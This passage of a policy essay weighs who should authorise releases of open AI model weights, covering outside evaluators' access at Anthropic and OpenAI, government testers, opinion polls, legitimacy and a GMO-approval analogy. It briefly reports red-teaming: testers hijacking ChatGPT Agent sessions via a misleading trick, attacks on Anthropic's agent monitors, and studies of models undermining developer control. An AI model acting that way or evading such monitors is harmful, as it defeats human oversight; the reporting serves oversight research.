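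The public saw much less than METR did. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

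METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in the public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A regulator who read only the public report would have missed how close the company was to the threshold.

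The redactions also kept the evidence from elected politicians. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report in November. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), she accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

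White's grounds are a weak reason to refuse Byrne's second request, because a document shown to a committee in confidence reaches competitors only if someone leaks it. A body with authority over releases would have an even stronger claim to the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that developers file unredacted reports with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes about what to withhold from the public.

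### OpenAI's four assessors

In November OpenAI agreed terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it calls "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither pilot concerns releasing model weights.

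Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access, but the actual terms are narrower. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before it can talk substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

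Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the terms broke Altman's promise. In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo could discuss the limits publicly because it had negotiated the right to do so. If it had been unable to disclose them, readers might have taken an inconclusive result as reassurance.

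| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic grants employee-like access | OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor and limits Apollo's contact with staff |
| Redaction | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Apollo can explain its limits |
| Timing | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for delays; Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks |

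Both companies invited the evaluators and could decline to invite them again. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have given it access and free use of their models. METR doesn't depend on these companies for pay, but its work would be much harder without them.

### What government testers can do

AISI is the better funded of the two main government testers. In 2025 it had annual funding of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. It can also use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with 5,448 advanced chips, enough in principle to retrain a model as large as Kimi K3. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in the 2024 budget year. CAISI can draw on other agencies' experts, but a budget that size could not pay for many large retraining experiments.

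Both bodies depend on developers' cooperation before a release. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. In December a British minister told Parliament that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). Both statements can be true, since AISI can test most leading models and still have no way to compel a company that refuses.

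The two bodies have been useful when companies gave them access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other defences made them harmless, but CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a trick that misleads the AI and took control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It also gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, and models without the usual refusals. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards.

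Government testing has also missed weaknesses. US officials and AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before its launch in June 2026, yet researchers at Amazon found a way around some of them after the launch. An agency can run out of time, too. A law OpenAI proposed the same month would require CAISI to test frontier models before release, but would let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If an understaffed CAISI missed the deadline for an open-weight model, it would lose its only chance to give a useful warning.

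### What developers miss

Supporters of outside review can reply that developers often don't know enough either. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that its models carried very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no", used a sample too small to show much, and left out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. METR also reports that, in separate work, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

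These cases show that people can misjudge a system they know well. Developers may test only the attacks they have already thought of, and staff who built a safeguard have reasons to believe it works. OpenAI itself describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation".

However, finding a flaw is easier than judging a whole release. CAISI needed to find only two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, whereas a body that approves a model has to consider every serious way people could misuse it. The outsiders in these cases also had access or information from the developer. These cases are good evidence for adding outside testers to the developer's review, but weaker evidence that outsiders could judge a release without relying on what the developer knows.

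Neither developers nor outsiders can see much of what happens after an open release. Kembery and colleagues point out that this leaves decision-makers less able to judge what malicious users can do. The developer knows more about how the model was made, but has no comparable advantage in predicting how strangers will change it.

### Matching power to access

An outside body needs less access to a model to justify vetoing its release than to justify approving it. A veto requires evidence of one serious danger, which a tester with black-box access can sometimes provide by getting the model to break into a simulated network. Before approving a release, the body needs good reason to think that no such danger exists, and the model's refusal to answer a series of questions isn't enough.

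| What the reviewers have | What they could reasonably hold |
|---|---|
| The developer's published reports | Advice |
| Black-box access | Advice, and a veto if they can demonstrate a danger |
| The weights, permission to retrain, and enough time | A veto |
| All of these, plus training records and unredacted test results | Approval |

METR's access at Anthropic gave it close to the level of information in the last row, but METR used that access to answer a different question and has no power over releases. AISI has tested many models for hacking ability and has the skills to support a veto on those grounds, but it can't count on getting the weights in time. CAISI would need a larger budget to approve every frontier release without long delays.

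An outside body's access to information also depends on its power. Anthropic could turn AISI away because it did not need AISI's consent. If Anthropic had needed that consent, AISI could have refused to start its review until it had the model and the records. Outsiders' lack of information is a weak reason to deny them authority, since authority would help them get that information.

Lack of expertise is a better reason for caution. An agency with the power to approve releases but too few testers would have to choose between approving models it did not understand and holding back safe ones. Congress could give the agency a veto first and add the power to approve releases once it had shown it could test models on time. The drawback is that, until then, models with dangers the agency overlooked would be released.

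## What the public wants and what makes a decision-maker legitimate

People could object that nobody gave an agency the right to decide, even if it had skilled testers and every record it asked for. Political theorists trace that right to three main sources. The first is consent, meaning that the people affected agreed to the arrangement or elected someone to decide for them. The second is fair procedure, in which the decision-maker has no stake in the outcome, hears the people affected, applies the same rules to everyone and gives reasons. The third is good results, since even an unelected body may deserve acceptance if it protects people better than the alternatives would.

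Procedure seems to matter a great deal. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that Chicago residents' views of the police and courts depended more on whether officials treated them fairly than on whether they got the outcome they wanted. A developer might similarly accept a refusal after a fair hearing.

| | Consent or representation | Fair procedure | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Weakest: the public does not choose its leaders | Weakest: it judges its own release | Knows the model best, but may profit from a harmful release |
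| Expert panel | Weak, unless elected officials appoint it and set its limits | Strongest, if members have no stake and publish their reasons | Good at judging technical risk, but cannot enforce its decisions alone |
| Elected government | Strongest for its own citizens; none for foreigners | Strong with published rules and courts; weak if it acts by private letter | Can enforce its decisions, but may lack testers |
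| International body | Covers the most people, but through governments that some of them never elected | Strong only if powerful countries follow the same rules | Could protect every country, but may act too slowly |

Governments rank first on consent, and panels rank first on procedure. Nobody can rank the four on results with much confidence, because companies have made nearly all the decisions about releasing weights.

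### Access to AI and control over it

Companies often say they "democratise" AI by publishing a model. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of the word: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits, and sharing control over decisions about it. The last of these concerns who decides how much access people should have to the other three.

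*Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that when papers stated a purpose for democratising a technology, it was mainly to increase access and use. However, 75% of the papers it examined did not state a purpose.

Stable Diffusion shows how a release can widen access while leaving the public out of the decision. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, said that "nobody knows what's best" for people in Vietnam except the Vietnamese. Open weights let programmers in Hanoi adapt the image generator to their own needs, but also let strangers make fake sexual images of people in Hanoi, who had no vote on the release. Mostaque warned against letting "a centralised, unelected entity" control the most powerful technology, though Stability AI was also unelected. Seger and colleagues point out that he was defending open release, not explaining who should decide on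 it.

Seger and colleagues therefore put shared control ahead of access. If the people affected would choose to restrict a model, as they restrict some medicines, restricting it is the more democratic outcome. People can also benefit from a technology without having it themselves. Few people need an AI tool for designing drugs, and someone could use the same tool to design poisons. If only a few licensed laboratories ran it, everyone could still get the medicines.

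The permanence of open weights protects users against abuse of power, including by elected governments. But it mostly helps people who have the skills and hardware to run the model, and it gives nobody a say before the release.

### Polls on open release and on who should decide

The most direct figures on open release are more than three years old. YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online from 2 to 6 September 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. The institute's announcement, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, reported that 47% opposed open sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it, leaving about 30% who did neither. The institute did not include the exact question in the announcement, but explained that it avoided the word "weights" because most respondents probably would not know it.

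In the same survey, 66% wanted to require AI companies to give government regulators a board seat. A regulator on the board would hear of a planned release but could not stop it with one vote.

The institute polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024, and TIME reported that 63% thought exporting powerful models to potential adversaries such as China should be illegal, while 14% disagreed. Anyone in China can download published weights, so voters who want to keep American models out of China have a reason to oppose publishing them, though respondents may not have made that connection.

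The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults who should determine the development of AI that matches or exceeds human experts. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top choices, and the companies developing AI came fourth. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that a Fox News survey of registered voters that December found little agreement on who should regulate AI, although eight in ten wanted careful development. *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (MediaPost, 2026) reported in October that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. People may accept a specific regulator when a pollster suggests one, but disagree when they have to choose from a list.

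None of these pollsters asked who should decide whether a company may publish a model's weights.

### Polls on testing and approval before release

More pollsters have asked about checks on AI models before release. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* covers a January 2025 survey that the AI Policy Institute ran for the publication. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports on a survey by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The exact questions are available for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) and for the survey reported in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) by the polling company Verasight.

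| Poll of Americans | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | January 2025, general public | Safety rules plus approval by a government board before deployment, or no regulation | 73% rules and approval, 7% no regulation, 20% unsure |
| The Hill | May 2026, Republican voters | Mandatory testing, voluntary testing or none | 71% mandatory, 17% voluntary, 12% none |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Should companies be "required to submit them for government safety review", or free to choose? | 65% required, 22% voluntary, 14% unsure |
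| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 adults | Support for having the most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | 89% support |
| Verasight | Same survey | Federal authority to block a risky system | 80% support |

The January 2025 question comes closest to asking about licensing, but it combined approval with safety and security rules, so some respondents may have wanted only the rules. The public also seems to support a government veto, but the polls don't show whether people would prefer that to a power of approval. Respondents probably take "release" to mean a new version of ChatGPT rather than files that nobody can take back. If they knew the difference, some might want a stricter check, while others might value having a model that no company can withdraw.

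The figures are good evidence that Americans want someone outside the company to check powerful models, but much weaker evidence of what they think about open weights. Hashim and colleagues report that a newer Transformer poll, from December 2026, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. People can want a slowdown whether they favour open or closed models.

### How the question shapes the answer

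In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, support for a temporary ban on building more powerful AI depended heavily on the alternative offered. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of respondents chose the ban. When it was mandatory safety measures, only 21% of the same people chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. Likewise, many of the 47% who opposed open sourcing in 2023 might accept it for a model that had passed a strict test.

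Small differences in wording also seem to matter. In the June survey, 59% supported government safety testing, but 71% supported a bill requiring companies to conduct safety tests before release. People may prefer that companies do the testing, or they may have reacted to the different arguments that came with each question. The institute did not vary one phrase at a time, so its results do not show which explanation is right. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five American polls with different wordings and found that between 55% and 77% thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

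Sponsors can influence results through the questions they choose. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for caution. The Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, described Congress in its *Nationwide Survey* (2023) as representing "the public interest" and contrasted it with companies' "profit motives". Even with that wording, only 41% of the 1,208 registered voters said Congress should be the driving force behind AI rules. Strong support for outside checks also appears in polls that campaigners didn't sponsor. Verasight sponsored its own survey, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

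Most people also know little about these models. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% had heard of ChatGPT but only 31% of DeepSeek. People who recognise the name may still not know what weights are.

### Trust in companies and in government

Americans tend to prefer that the government, rather than companies, set AI safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 62% wanted the government to set the standards and check compliance, and 24% wanted companies to do both. Verasight found that 43% thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

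That preference does not imply trust in the people currently in office. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll in which 67% of American adults disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with slightly under half who said the same about competing with China.

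People can also side with a company against the government. In a poll published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include technology companies, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and 29% disagreed. This is consistent with support for government safety standards, because the question concerned the government's own use of AI. Together, the answers suggest that many people want a check on both companies and officials, which favours a body with some independence from each. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found in 2025 that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to run AI safety tests.

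### Opinion in other countries

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, the two governments with the most power over frontier developers. People's trust in their own government varied widely. In India 89% trusted it, while Americans were divided, with 44% trusting it and 47% not.

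*Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that people surveyed in six countries did not favour deregulation. But in many of the 30 countries covered by Ipsos surveys in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025. These surveys measured general attitudes to AI and its regulation, not views on publishing weights.

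### Asking people after they have heard the evidence

A deliberative forum is meant to show what people would think if they had time to learn about an issue. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population, let them question experts from different sides, and often survey them before and after. Seger and colleagues argue that this gives a forum a stronger claim to legitimacy than a public consultation, whose participants mostly choose themselves.

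Opinions can change a great deal in such a setting. In 2019, organisers brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss national policy. Among the Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%. A forum on open weights could make people more cautious after they learn that nobody can recall a model once its weights are released, or more open to release after they learn that a similar Chinese model is already public.

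AI companies have tried related methods. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University held online discussions with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about how chatbots should behave. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, consider both efforts promising first steps. But neither dealt with releasing weights, and each company chose the subject and could ignore the answers.

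A cheaper method is to brief people within a survey. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) did this in a questionnaire on AI, which told respondents, for example, that some programs had broken regulations without being instructed to. A briefing produces better-informed answers, but whoever writes it chooses which facts respondents see, so in a survey on open weights, both supporters and critics of release should approve the text.

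### Majority opinion and technical risk

One objection to following public opinion is that most people cannot judge how dangerous a model is. A voter who has never heard of model weights has no useful view on whether retraining would restore a model's knowledge of viruses. A majority might also block a harmless model out of fear after a widely reported cyberattack.

The objection is right about measuring the danger, but someone must still decide how much danger to accept. Suppose experts estimate that publishing a model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is one expected death a year. They also expect cheap medical advice from the model to save five lives a year, so release would save more lives than it takes on average. A reasonable person might still refuse any avoidable chance of a disaster that large, or object that the people saved are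 not the people who would die, and no test of the model can show that this person is wrong.

Health services already separate questions about values from questions about evidence. From 2002, the British agency NICE, which advises on which treatments the public health service should pay for, had a Citizens Council of 30 ordinary people. The council advised on values, such as whether severely ill patients should get priority, while specialists assessed the evidence on each treatment. A citizens' forum could similarly advise legislators on how much risk from open weights to allow, and leave the testing to specialists.

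Facts and values are harder to separate when the experts are unsure. If the chance of the attack could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths range from one every hundred years to ten a year. At the low end the model saves far more people than it kills, and at the high end it kills twice as many as it saves. Choosing which estimate to act on partly means deciding how cautious to be. The forum would therefore have to recommend what testers should do when they cannot narrow the range, or the testers would make that choice themselves.

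## What the approval of genetically modified organisms shows

Governments have already had to decide who may release something that can spread and may be impossible to recall. Genetically modified organisms (GMOs) are plants, animals and microbes whose genes people have altered in ways that do not occur naturally. Once released, they may reproduce and cross borders, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) describes the effects as possibly irreversible. Many governments therefore require approval before a GMO is released, and the EU requires it even if the developer gives the organism away.

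Few people seem to have compared these approval systems with decisions about model weights. AI researchers have more often referred to the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists discussed the risks of combining DNA from different species. A 2017 conference on AI safety used the same site. Özcan and colleagues proposed their tiers of openness partly because nobody can recall published weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for independent evaluation before the release of any model that might help create weapons of mass destruction. GMO regulators reasoned in much the same way, and they have since had forty years to learn what problems arise.

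### The ice-minus dispute

In the 1970s Steven Lindow, then a doctoral student, discovered that a common bacterium makes plants freeze at higher temperatures. Modern Farmer's *The First GMO Field Tests* (2014) puts this frost damage at $1.5 billion a year. Lindow and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene responsible. They hoped farmers could spray the altered bacteria, known as "ice-minus", on crops to crowd out the natural kind.

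The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, banned releases of genetically modified organisms in 1976. Two years later it allowed its director to make exceptions. Berkeley needed NIH's approval because it took NIH money for genetic research, whereas a company that took none could choose whether to apply. In September 1982 Lindow and a colleague asked to spray crops at six sites. NIH's advisory committee voted 7 to 5 in favour, with two abstentions, but the director postponed the decision. After the scientists reduced the plan to one site, the committee approved it 19 to 0 and the director agreed.

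A group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in May 1984 a judge stopped the experiment a week before it was due to begin. The D.C. Circuit upheld that order in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), though it let NIH go on considering other releases. The judges objected that NIH had hardly considered what would happen if the bacteria spread beyond the plot, but they did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. NIH's only record of considering the question was one sentence, which a reviewer had taken almost word for word from the scientists' own proposal. One judge agreed with the result but complained that Rifkin's group had ignored NIH's invitation to comment and then delayed the experiment through the courts.

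A panel reviewing model weights could make NIH's mistake by repeating the developer's safety report. Even if its members unanimously reached the right answer, they might give outsiders no reason to believe it.

The dispute then moved to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides and treated the bacteria as one. Its authority did not depend on who paid for the research. In November 1985 EPA (1985) let Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company that had licensed Lindow's technology, test ice-minus on 2,400 strawberry plants in a 0.2-acre plot surrounded by 15 metres of bare soil. The company had to take samples for at least a year. EPA had consulted other agencies, outside scientists and Rifkin's group. The following March a federal judge ruled the permit lawful, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

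By then the company had admitted testing the bacteria on trees on its roof without telling EPA. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules* reported that one tree had developed a canker, which the company left out of its permit application. EPA suspended the permit and proposed a $20,000 fine, which it later reduced to $13,000. Monterey County, where the company had planned to spray, banned the test. The Los Angeles Times' *Monterey County Supervisors Ban Altered Bacterium* noted that California law generally forbade counties to regulate pesticides. The company nevertheless moved the test to Contra Costa County, where it sprayed its strawberries on 24 April 1987, according to EBSCO's *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment*. Lindow's team planted treated potatoes in another county that spring, and trespassers uprooted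 about half of them.

More than four and a half years had passed since the first application. Ice-minus never reached the market, partly because of regulation and partly because natural bacteria did almost the same job. Stephen Hall, a journalist who covered the tests, later told Modern Farmer that the caution had probably been excessive but made sense for a first release. Lindow's team had run dozens of safety experiments, but a secret test by another organisation gave the public a reason to distrust the whole field. If one AI developer concealed a bad test result before publishing weights, careful developers and the officials who approved their models would probably lose the public's trust too.

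### Three agencies and one framework

In June 1986, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* set out who would decide on later products. It concluded that existing laws were mostly sufficient and would protect the public sooner than new ones. A product's intended use determined which agency reviewed it. The FDA reviewed food and drugs, the EPA reviewed microbes used as pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviewed most plants and animals. If two agencies were responsible for the same product, one led the review. Some low-risk experiments needed no federal approval.

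This approach would work poorly for model weights because a model has no single intended use. The same weights might help a chemist design a pesticide and a criminal attack a hospital's network. Having a lead agency could still work if it borrowed specialists from the others, as the biotechnology agencies agreed to do.

The framework is still in force, but officials have become less worried about genetic engineering. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (May 2026) reported that decades of reviews had found no distinct set of plant pest risks in modified organisms compared with conventional plants and microbes. The department is considering lighter rules. In 2020 it issued a rule that regulated organisms by their properties instead of how they were made, but a court struck it down in December 2024.

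A licensing law for AI should likewise let the regulator exempt kinds of model that prove harmless. However, a good record is less reassuring for AI than for crops, because a new frontier model is usually more capable than any the regulator has seen, while a new variety of maize is still a familiar crop.

### An application in the EU

Suppose a company wants to sell a modified potato for European farmers to plant. Under Directive 2001/18/EC, it must first test the potato in the field, which requires written consent from a national authority. Its application to sell the potato must then include the trial results, an assessment of the risks to health and the environment, and a plan for monitoring the crop after release.

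| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Field trial | National authority consents or refuses | 90 days, plus up to 30 for public consultation |
| Application to sell | One national authority assesses the dossier | 90 days |
| Circulation | Commission sends the assessment to the other countries | 30 days |
| Objections | Other countries and the Commission | 60 days to object, 105 to reach agreement |
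| Dispute | Scientists advise, member states vote, and the Commission decides if they deadlock | 120 days, plus up to 90 for the scientific opinion |

If the national authority rejects the potato, the company may try another country's authority. The other countries can object, so the company can't rely on finding one favourable authority. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU agency of scientists, then advises on the risks. If the company wins consent, it can sell the potato throughout the EU for up to ten years. It must publish the monitoring results through the authorities and report any new danger immediately. A country with new evidence of risk can provisionally ban the potato.

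After the field trials, an undisputed application should take about six months, and a disputed one about 14 months if nobody pauses the review to ask for more information. Real cases have taken far longer. The German company BASF applied in 1996 to grow Amflora, a potato that produces starch for industry, and the Commission approved it in 2010. In 2013, after BASF had stopped selling the potato in Europe, an EU court annulled the approval because the Commission had not let the member states' committees vote on its revised drafts.

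Even the six-month timetable would be slow for AI, because a competitor outside the EU might publish a better model while a developer waited for approval.

### What happens when governments deadlock

Companies that want to sell GMOs as food or animal feed usually apply under a separate 2003 regulation, which sends every application to EFSA. The Commission then drafts a decision, and member states vote. To approve or reject it, they need a qualified majority, normally 55% of the countries with 65% of the EU's population. If there is no such majority either way, they vote again in an appeal committee. If that vote also fails, the Commission decides.

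Governments deadlocked over one application on 12 December 2025 and again on 27 January 2026, and the Commission adopted its decision on 10 March (European Commission, 2026). The European Parliament (2026) recorded two more inconclusive votes on another application in April and June 2026. When the European Commission (2025) authorised one modified crop and renewed the authorisations of three others after similar deadlocks, it said the law required it to decide. The authorisations covered imports but not cultivation.

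The European Parliament objects to the Commission authorising GMOs without a qualified majority, and calls the practice a "democratic deficit". The arrangement is supposed to let scientists measure the risk and elected governments decide whether to accept it. In practice, a government can avoid voting for an unpopular crop while expecting the Commission to approve it anyway, so voters can't easily tell who is responsible.

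Deadlock has had the opposite effect on some crops, keeping them out of European fields. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 member states opposed cultivation of a maize called 1507 and only five supported it. The opponents still lacked a qualified majority, and the Commission left the application undecided for years. By April 2015 the EU had authorised 58 GMOs for food or feed, but its farmers were growing only one commercially.

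If several governments shared authority over weight releases, they would need a rule for deadlock. Refusing the release would be safer than approving it, but a minority of countries could then block a useful model indefinitely. The rule might therefore require the governments to vote again within a few weeks, taking into account any new test results.

### Different rules in different countries

In 2015 the EU reduced its conflict over cultivation by letting each country opt out. A government can ban the growing of an authorised crop for reasons such as land use or the effect on farmers' incomes, but its reasons may not contradict EFSA's environmental risk assessment. Within months, 19 countries had excluded all or part of their territory. Countries that grow modified crops must take measures to stop them contaminating fields in neighbouring countries that ban them.

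In June 2026 the EU also relaxed its rules for plants made with newer methods such as gene editing. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. The Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026) explains that category 1 covers plants whose changes could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, and that the law will treat them much like ordinary crops. Countries may still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. The rules will apply two years after the regulation enters into force, so no earlier than July 2028.

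A public authority, not the breeder, confirms that a plant belongs in category 1. Under the framework that Z.ai helped write, the developer makes the equivalent choice between green, yellow and red.

Outside the EU, the Cartagena Protocol governs the movement of living GMOs between countries. It dates from 2000 and took effect in 2003, according to a University of Saskatchewan glossary. Under its central procedure, advance informed agreement, the importing country must receive a notice with information about the risks before the first shipment of seed or another GMO intended for release into the environment. The country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide. It may refuse even if the scientific evidence is uncertain, and a failure to respond does not count as consent.

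The procedure does not cover grain meant for food, animal feed or processing. The United States, Canada and Argentina grow a large share of the world's modified crops but are not parties to the protocol, so it cannot require them to make their exporters give notice. An importing country can still refuse American seed under its own law.

A similar treaty for weights would face a harder problem. A public download page reaches every country at once, so the developer would have to notify all of them. One country's refusal would either block the release worldwide or have almost no effect.

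### Where weights differ from organisms

People can copy weights much faster than a crop can spread, and some have reasons to keep a dangerous copy. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a modified maize, for animal feed only, because of concern that it might cause allergies. Two years later it turned up in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, the developer paid to keep the maize out of food, and by 2008 regulators considered it virtually gone from the American food supply. Removing it was possible because hardly anyone wanted StarLink in particular, whereas a criminal who had downloaded a model that could break into banks would not give it up.

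EPA's condition on StarLink maize also failed, because farmers and grain handlers mixed StarLink with other maize. A developer that published weights "for research only" would rely on a similar condition, but some users would break it on purpose.

Deliberate misuse is usually a minor concern in GMO approvals. The EPA asked whether ice-minus bacteria would outcompete natural bacteria or make plants ill, and it could answer by measuring the bacteria. A reviewer of model weights also has to consider what hostile people will do to the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that users may improve a released model well beyond the capabilities its safety evaluation found.

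Small trials are the part of GMO regulation that is hardest to reproduce for model weights. Under the EU directive, a developer may increase the scale of release "step by step", and only if the earlier steps appear safe. Containment can fail even for crops. In 2013 an Oregon farmer found modified wheat that nobody had approved for sale, 12 years after its developer's last trials in the state. But a trial on a fifth of an acre still limits the possible harm, whereas any public release of weights is worldwide.

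A developer could give the weights to vetted testers in a secure facility, then offer a hosted version to the public, and publish the weights last. The testers could retrain the model as an attacker would, and the hosted version would show how ordinary people use it. Neither stage would show what thousands of strangers might do with the weights over several years. Publishing a smaller model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, gives some evidence about that, but the larger model may have dangerous abilities that the smaller one lacks.
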